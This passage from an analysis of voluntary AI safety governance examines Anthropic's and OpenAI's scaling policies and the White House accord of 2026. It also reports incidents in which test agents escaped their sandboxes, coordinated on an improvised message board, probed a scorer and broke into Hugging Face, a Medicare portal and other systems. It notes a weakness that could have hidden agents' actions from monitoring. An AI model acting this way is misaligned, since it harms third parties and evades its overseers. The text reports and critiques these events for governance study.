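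An AI industry body could expel a member that refused to stop, but the company could keep training and selling models unless the law, its insurers or its customers required membership. Expulsion is an even weaker threat internationally. Many countries' chemical associations don't require members to adopt Responsible Care, according to *Voluntary Codes*, a study of such programmes, and some national versions are much less rigorous than Canada's.

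Outsiders would also need a way to tell whether the body was working. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a separate law made chemical plants publicly report what they released into the environment, whether or not they were members. Without those reports, the public would have had to rely on the companies' self-assessments, and might have credited the programme with improvements the industry was making anyway. An AI programme would need a similar public record, such as reports of serious incidents that members and non-members file under the same rules.

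## The frontier developers' promise to stop at dangerous capabilities

No industry body inspects frontier AI developers as INPO inspects nuclear plants. But since 2023 the developers have made public promises, which outsiders can at least compare with what they do. The most important promise for preventing catastrophes is to stop training or releasing a model if it becomes dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made this promise in September 2023 and narrowed it in February 2026.

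### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They agreed to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks, report publicly on what their models could do, and protect their model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) from theft. None of the eight commitments required a company to stop developing a model with dangerous capabilities. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody created a mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

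The promise to stop became international in May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included xAI, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu, as well as most of the large American developers. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself.

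### From a test to a safeguard

A safety framework is supposed to settle in advance which test result calls for which precaution. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of the company's framework, contains a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. Under that version, Anthropic had to proceed as follows:

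1. It compares each new model with the last one it tested thoroughly. It repeats the thorough tests if the model is much more capable, or if six months of smaller improvements have built up.
2. Its testers try to show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold. If they can't, Anthropic treats the model as though it had.
3. A model above the threshold needs protection against persistent attempts at misuse, and security strong enough to keep criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing it.
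4. If these safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic uses temporary measures that give the same assurance. If there are none, it withdraws the model or deletes the weights. It also stops training any model at least as capable until its security is good enough.

The second step puts the burden of proof on the company, which matters because the tests often give unclear results. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the safeguards were adequate, without needing a regulator's agreement. They then informed the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about the policy.

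### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's (2023) policy sorted models into safety levels loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It addressed catastrophes causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

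Anthropic allowed itself to lower a model's safety level if society's defences improved, but not because rivals had released similar models. According to a footnote, another company's model posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" do so. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic emphasised that it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

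The promise had one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen the restrictions after consulting governments. An ordinary commercial rival would hardly have qualified. However, Anthropic's directors could amend the whole policy, including the promise to stop, after consulting the Trust.

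The developers had weakened this promise in several places before 2026. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. By May 2025 its policy also contained a footnote that nearly reversed the one from 2023. If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

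That same month, Anthropic applied its third-level safeguards to a model for the first time, and dropped the requirement that they stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting around its filters, and that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect that threat. That may be right, but a company is under less pressure to build a safeguard if it can redefine it in the month it is due.

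### The change of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what its rivals do. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic declines to follow them on its own.

For "highly capable" models, it promises to delay in only two situations. The term currently covers only models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The table compares the two versions for a developer that has such a model but can't show that it is safe enough.

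| Anthropic's position | Promise in 2023 | Promise in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It has a significant lead | Pause | Delay while the lead lasts |
| All its close rivals have strong safety measures | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| A close rival lacks strong safety measures | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | No promise to delay |

When Anthropic is ahead, it will wait for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The decision therefore depends on what the company believes about its rivals, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether it is ahead.

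In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that better models were available before the studies ended. Another threshold was whether a model could do all the work of a junior researcher. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet do this, but conceded that ruling it out required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

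The second reason was that American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth, whereas Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer. The third was that one company might be unable to put the highest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cited a RAND study which found that stopping the most capable states from stealing model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

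Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Openly withdrawing a promise is more honest than weakening its terms, though both leave the company with fewer duties.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything, since Anthropic had been expected to keep its own. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business.

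The texts support these critics on the main point, because the 2023 promise applied regardless of what ordinary rivals did, while the 2026 promise depends on what they do. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the policy always allowed amendments and that the company published its reasons. But Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless rivals continued. Because it withdrew the promise before that happened, nobody knows whether it would have kept it.

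Some of the new rules are stricter than the old ones. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. An outside expert must review any report that covers highly capable models and leaves out information needed to judge the risk. If Anthropic wants to continue mainly because rivals are dangerous anyway, the directors and the Trust must both approve the report. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. These rules make it harder for executives to make a reckless decision quietly, but they don't require anyone to stop.

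### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, but The Decoder notes that OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, determine that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

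OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's in that it applies only after a rival has released something dangerous. Anthropic's policy lets the company end a delay if it believes a rival is close behind. OpenAI also sets a minimum for its own safeguards.

That minimum could be low. Suppose a rival's model carries a 2% chance of catastrophe each year and OpenAI lowers its safeguards until its own model carries 1.5%. OpenAI's model would still be safer, but if the risks are independent, the combined chance would be about 3.5%. Only the condition about overall risk would rule this out, and OpenAI judges whether it has met that condition.

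The argument that one's own dangerous model adds little risk once a rival has released one is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist who can already get help from a rival's unprotected model gains little from OpenAI's. But each additional model that might escape its developer's control adds another chance of an escape, whatever rivals have released.

### How well companies kept their promises

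Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators of compliance, such as whether a company tests its own models for dangers. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, had the top six scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The forum may help its members improve, but companies that already invest in safety may also be more likely to join, as large companies with reputations to protect were in the chemical industry.

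Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. The study gives the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because the software company Palantir got zero in one count and full marks in the other. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. This is a serious gap because a thief who has the weights can run a model without its developer's filters, which adds to catastrophic risk. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of testing for the full range of dangers in the commitments, which included weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

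These scores can be too high or too low. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that produce either. A company with excellent security might have scored zero because it kept the details from potential thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that promises about model weights made little sense for some of the companies because they hardly develop models.

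The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, asks a panel of experts to grade developers in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above a C+. Unlike yes-or-no indicators, experts can weigh a company's plans, but they too depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

Published documents can't show whether staff follow a procedure when a launch is late, whether a safeguard would stop a determined attacker, or whether a company would have acted the same way without its promise. The White House commitments contained no duty to stop, so even a perfect score on them wouldn't show whether a company would stop.

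In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy. It reported that it had completed one set of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, it hadn't designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy required. It judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that testers wouldn't have to rush.

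The company deserves credit for publishing failures that outsiders would probably never have found. But it wrote the rules, discovered the breaches and decided they were harmless, then relaxed one of the rules it had broken. INPO's inspectors had their limits, but they did not work for the plant they were inspecting.

### What the frameworks left behind

The work a company does to prepare to keep a promise can remain useful even if it later withdraws the promise. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to build classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and a model's answers and block help with weapons. It started using them in May 2025 and found that it could afford them. The frameworks also gave safety staff a recognised place in release decisions by creating jobs and procedures, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's advisory group.

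OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", in which one company's example encourages others to improve. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the companies also had other reasons to act. A nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, had first suggested such policies, and the British government was urging developers to adopt them in 2023.

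One developer's example may spread to others through the labour market. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that many recruits came to Anthropic, where he is chief executive, because of some responsible practice. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is an ethics-based incentive because the reward for good conduct is better staff.

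In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some applicants name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He objects more to Anthropic also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race as well. If the best safety practice in the industry is still inadequate, he argues, the good example Anthropic sets may not make up for speeding up the race.

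The voluntary frameworks' clearest achievement is in law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, describes them as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Legislators could require practices that companies had already shown to be feasible. In 2026 OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its safety practices align with the Californian and European rules. A voluntary promise can therefore matter a good deal even if the company later changes its mind, provided a legislature has copied it first. However, legislators mainly copied the duty to write and publish a framework.

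### Whether a conditional promise can restrain a race

Anthropic argues that its promise should be conditional because pausing alone could leave the world less safe. The most careless developers would then set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others.

The two-developer game from the race models shows when this argument holds. If both developers are careless, the chance of disaster is 36%. If one of them stops, it falls to 20%, so a lone pause helps unless the developer could have made its rival safer by continuing. Suppose the developer would add only a 5% risk of its own by continuing carefully. Its research and example would then have to cut the rival's risk from 20% to below about 16% for continuing to be safer. That is possible, but Anthropic gave no estimate of such an effect when it changed the policy.

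A conditional promise could work better than a lone pause if each developer knew that its carelessness would make its rival careless too. In the game, a careless developer would then earn 32 rather than 80, so it would do better to take care and earn 50. But the rival would have to find out in time. In the longer race that Han and colleagues modelled, copying a rival's last move achieved nothing because the unsafe developer already had its lead. OpenAI's clause has this weakness because OpenAI would respond only after a release.

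Anthropic's second condition is also demanding because it requires strong evidence about every close competitor, so one secretive or careless company is enough to release Anthropic from this part of its promise. If there were five close competitors, each with an independent 90% chance of providing such evidence, the chance that all five would provide it would be only about 59%.

Anthropic's promise to wait applies only when it has a significant lead, which is when waiting would set it back least against its rivals. Developers have the most to fear from losing time when they are level with each other. But if two level developers had both made this promise, neither would have a significant lead, so both could keep racing without breaking it.

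Fudenberg and Koh found a more hopeful case, a middle range of danger in which firms hold back if they trust each other to do the same. Anthropic intends its policy to help here by encouraging developers to show each other evidence of their precautions and so avoid an accidental race to the bottom. The evidence would have to convince a competitor, which is one reason for letting outside auditors collect it.

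Developers can also stop without having promised to. In November 2026, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. It also postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, until January, to strengthen its security and move staff to safety work. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei called the delays costly and described the six weeks as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. The company had gone public less than two weeks earlier.

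The pause counts against the prediction that Anthropic would do nothing to interfere with its business. But a rival deciding in October whether to slow down could not have relied on the pause, because Anthropic had not committed to it and could end it at any time.

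## The AI agent intrusions of 2026 and the pauses that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack another company. The break-in is the best documented of several that year. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work afterwards, although no court or regulator had ordered them to.

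None of these events was a catastrophe. Nobody died, and no reported loss came near the billion-dollar threshold in California's definition. But a developer would rely on much the same staff and alarms to stop a larger accident, so its handling of a small one gives some indication of how well it would do.

### Six weeks of warnings

According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents were supposed to work separately and, in many cases, without internet access. On 12 May, during a training run, one of them left a note for other agents in a shared internal service. More notes followed, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both problems around then, but in early July the leaders responsible for handling such incidents still didn't know about the message board.

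A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the shared service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI repaired and rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

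Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some private data and login credentials. In less than 13 hours, they went from one compromised server to administrator access across several of the company's systems.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began. Its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised its agents were responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and made the connection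 public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it calls the incident a "warning shot" and accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

OpenAI already had safeguards that would have helped, but it hadn't applied them to the tests. It protected its public products with standing instructions, filters and automated reviewers, and it used software to read the written reasoning of many models in training. When it later repeated the tests with ChatGPT's usual setup, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding computer systems could fall by a factor of more than 100.

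OpenAI had a good reason for switching off some protections, since the tests measure what a model can do without them. But it could have monitored the agents without restricting what they could do. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

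Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the amount at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. Customers can reward a company for making its products safer, but they rarely see its internal tests. That may partly explain the gap, though OpenAI attributes it to having concentrated on the work it considered riskiest.

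Since the incident, responders to the most severe alerts have had to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, a test continued unless staff had a reason to stop it. The new rule would have required a pause on 27 June if that day's alert had been rated severe enough, because responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

### An investigation by invitation

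OpenAI asked two outside organisations to study the agents' behaviour: METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on ways to control AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents were apparently trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

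Many of the agents had tasks that could not be completed as intended. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. It is now expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. They received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned, far more than three people could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

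OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all the records came from the last week of that period. Fortune (2026) described that week as the investigation's whole scope. The investigators didn't cover the warnings in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. The evidence about which employees knew what, and when, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from any removals disclosed in the report.

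METR's staff knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and they admit that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who needs the company's invitation has a reason to be gentle. INPO's inspectors went back to Peach Bottom early because the plant was performing badly, while METR could return to OpenAI only if OpenAI agreed.

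### When OpenAI told the people affected

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reviewed its earlier tests and training and found more incidents. In one of them, it had set an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents released to the Australian parliament, with dates in Australian time:

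- **19 June:** The agent breaks into the portal.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's security staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **19 September:** The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

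OpenAI had therefore known about the breach for at least 29 days when it told the agency, 83 days after the breach itself. During those 29 days, the people who could repair the weakness in the government system did not know about it. The Australian government was responsible for the later delay.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney in October to apologise to a parliamentary inquiry. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He accepted that waiting was a mistake and agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

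OpenAI had told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection. It could hardly have kept the secret, because Hugging Face was already investigating and had found an OpenAI server's name in its evidence. OpenAI was least open about a third incident, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year. Nolan (2026) reports that some employees had known about it for weeks, but OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. The company then acknowledged that such incidents called for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). OpenAI wrote to Services Australia five days after that statement, though the timing doesn't prove that the criticism prompted the email.

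The differences fit a simple calculation. Suppose a company loses 10 if it admits a breach and 50 if it is caught hiding one. Hiding the breach then has a lower expected loss whenever the chance of being caught is below 20%. That chance was close to 100% for Hugging Face but low for Medicare. A company that cared only about its own losses would therefore have told Hugging Face immediately but not informed Australia.

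OpenAI did tell Australia, which counts in favour of voluntary reporting. It also had a practical reason for being slow, since its review covered billions of test and training runs. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was spending over $500,000 a day on the search. But three incidents are too few to show how OpenAI decides what to report, and outsiders can't count any it chose not to disclose.

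The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI has promised to notify affected organisations of future breaches immediately. Kwon also supported a legal duty to report breaches, which Australia was considering. Such a duty would discourage companies from staying silent about breaches, but it would still depend on somebody discovering them.

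Other developers had similar problems. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. The Decoder notes that METR had documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

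### What the companies stopped

The table shows four decisions to hold back work or a release between July and September. In each case the company itself decided.

| Decision | What preceded it | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | The Hugging Face intrusion, and signs that a new model might be very dangerous in cyberattacks | Part of the training of its latest models for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run |
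| Anthropic's halt | Break-ins by its models during tests | External cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's second pause | A research model's unauthorised internet access | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | A public release planned for October | Open-ended |

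OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this type of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*.

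The Hugging Face intrusion was one of two reasons OpenAI gave for its pause. The other was preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI suspended many Astra runs until it could move them to more secure systems. The suspension is some of the best evidence that a written threshold can slow a developer before the model has done any harm. However, OpenAI made the decision within weeks of the intrusion, so nobody can tell how strictly it would have applied the framework if the intrusion had not happened.

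In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause became public on 25 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites that summer. In one case, agents had posted freely available Securities and Exchange Commission information elsewhere on the internet. But OpenAI later gave a different reason for the pause, saying that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. In ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI also dates the restart to 1 October, so the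 11-day pause must have begun on about 20 September, before it became public.

OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks a rival or official who relied on its announcements would have thought the most capable models were still on hold. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that a separate review by METR and Redwood had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards on its products, but neither organisation had verified this.

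Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### Restraint without a legal order

These decisions are evidence that voluntary restraint is possible even in a race. Lawmakers were pressing developers to slow down, but President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI was unlikely to be trying to avoid an imminent federal ban. It still gave up training time, accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research, and withheld a product. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were also calling for slower development across the industry.

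OpenAI also became quicker to pause work. In early July, it found agents in control of an internal service and restarted its tests within two days. In September, it halted work on its most capable models for 11 days because one research model had limited internet access. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its research systems. Some escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they exposed before it resumed training.

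But it took an attack on another company to bring this change. The earlier warnings had reached OpenAI's staff and led to repairs but not to a pause. A developer may not get the chance to learn from a catastrophe in the same way. Anthropic's partly precautionary pause in November was more encouraging, but it too came after a summer of break-ins.

The companies also decided what counted as a pause and when it ended. OpenAI cites its first pause as proof that it honours its commitment to slow down when the risk is unacceptable, but acknowledges that the pause "did not halt all research". A board committee oversees the company's safety practices, but this doesn't give outsiders the power to keep a pause in force, as the nuclear regulator can.

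OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of one of its research clusters and reached passwords for its cloud services, so continuing to train on those systems would have put its own work at risk. Its decision to repair them is therefore weak evidence of whether it would stop for a danger that fell almost entirely on other people. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, since OpenAI acted on test results before the public could use the model. But customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions, so ordinary commercial caution could have led to the same decision.

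## The safety pledges of autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause in the summer of 2026 and when to resume. On 29 September, during OpenAI's second pause, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities"), promising the White House that outsiders would check part of their safety work. Several industry leaders also made their own proposals that autumn. The proposals differ in what a developer would have to do and in who would notice if the developer failed to do it.

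### The four commitments

Executives of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord with President Trump. It fits on one page. According to the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promised to:

1. monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that they don't break into computer systems;
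2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to fix any problems;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work;
4. name an independent committee of its board to receive the reports of the internal team and the auditor, and to make sure the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards.

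The first commitment covers training as well as release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so a check before release would have missed the attack. The fourth commitment could also have helped at OpenAI, where early warnings didn't reach the leaders responsible for incidents. A board committee that regularly asked for reports might have learned of the warnings sooner.

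None of the four commitments requires a company to stop developing or to withhold a dangerous model. In this respect the accord is similar to the White House commitments of 2023 and weaker than the companies' own safety frameworks once were.

### Who hires the auditor, and who reads the report

The accord doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. It also creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. A later White House statement refers to the companies hiring their auditors, which suggests that each will choose and pay its own.

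A developer could then prefer an auditor that asks few questions, which would discourage auditors from asking more if they want their contracts renewed. The accord has no equivalent of the refundable fee that made careful auditing profitable in Bova and colleagues' model.

The auditor also has to assess only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a company designs its monitoring to catch 60% of the times an agent leaves its restricted environment, and it does. The auditor can then give the company a clean report. But if agents leave ten times, and the monitoring has an independent 60% chance of catching each one, the chance that it misses at least one is more than 99%. Certifiers in the chemical industry faced a similar limit.

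The auditor's findings go to the board committee. The commitments don't require the company to publish them or show them to the government, so a customer or a rival may never learn that an audit went badly. INPO's grades for nuclear plants were confidential too, but plant owners also answered to a regulator with its own inspectors.

Signatories face no penalty for breaking the accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under the director of national intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the force will coordinate federal policy and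 report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. Neither task involves inspecting the signatories.

### The deadlines set in December

Members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and set dates for some of the commitments. The table combines the terms Reuters reported with a fuller White House quotation from *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

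| Deadline | What should happen by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company forms its internal team and hires an external auditor. |
| 31 December 2026 | The companies announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor their models' alignment. |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls are in place. |
| 31 January 2027 | Each company's board committee meets to review compliance with the accord. |

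The dates make the accord easier to test. From 1 January, a journalist can ask each company for the name of its auditor, and a refusal would also be informative. Few voluntary schemes set deadlines so soon after signing.

But most of these deadlines are for preparations. The companies have to hire an auditor by the end of December, but there is no date for its first report. They need only a timeline for the technical controls by then, and that timeline could run for years. The standards are due a month later, so an auditor hired on time may at first have no agreed standards to measure against. The board committees could hold their first reviews before any auditor has finished its work. Those reviews are also a softer promise than the rest, because the White House said the companies "will aim" to hold them but "committed" to having the standards in place. It also called the standards "minimum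 internal standards", which leaves open whether all six companies will share them.

### How a promise could become enforceable

The best argument that the accord has some legal force relies on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices in the United States. A company that voluntarily promises an audit, advertises its safety on that basis and never has the audit may have deceived its customers. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, therefore argues that the FTC can enforce commitments like those in the accord.

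The legal test is broad. The National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* explains that the FTC looks for a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice. Implied claims and half-truths count, and a claim that misleads only a significant minority of consumers can count too. A company that called its controls "robust" while hiding an auditor's warning could therefore be in legal trouble even if it never stated an outright falsehood.

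The next table applies this test to four things a signatory might do. The answers are estimates, because the FTC hasn't yet brought a case over the accord.

| Conduct | Could the FTC call it deceptive? |
|---|---|
| A company announces an external auditor but never hires one. | Very likely |
| It calls the auditor independent, though the auditor's owner is one of its largest investors. | Probably, as a half-truth |
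| It sets weak controls and describes them accurately. | No |
| It openly leaves the accord. | Probably not, unless it had misled customers about its plans |

The third row is the most important for catastrophes. Deception law punishes companies whose conduct doesn't match their words, so a company can comply by promising less. An investigator can check a promise to catch 99% of escapes against the company's records, but it is unclear when a promise of "robust" controls becomes false. Stricter enforcement might therefore make future pledges vaguer. It would also be hard to accuse Anthropic of deception for retreating from its promise to pause, because it announced the change openly.

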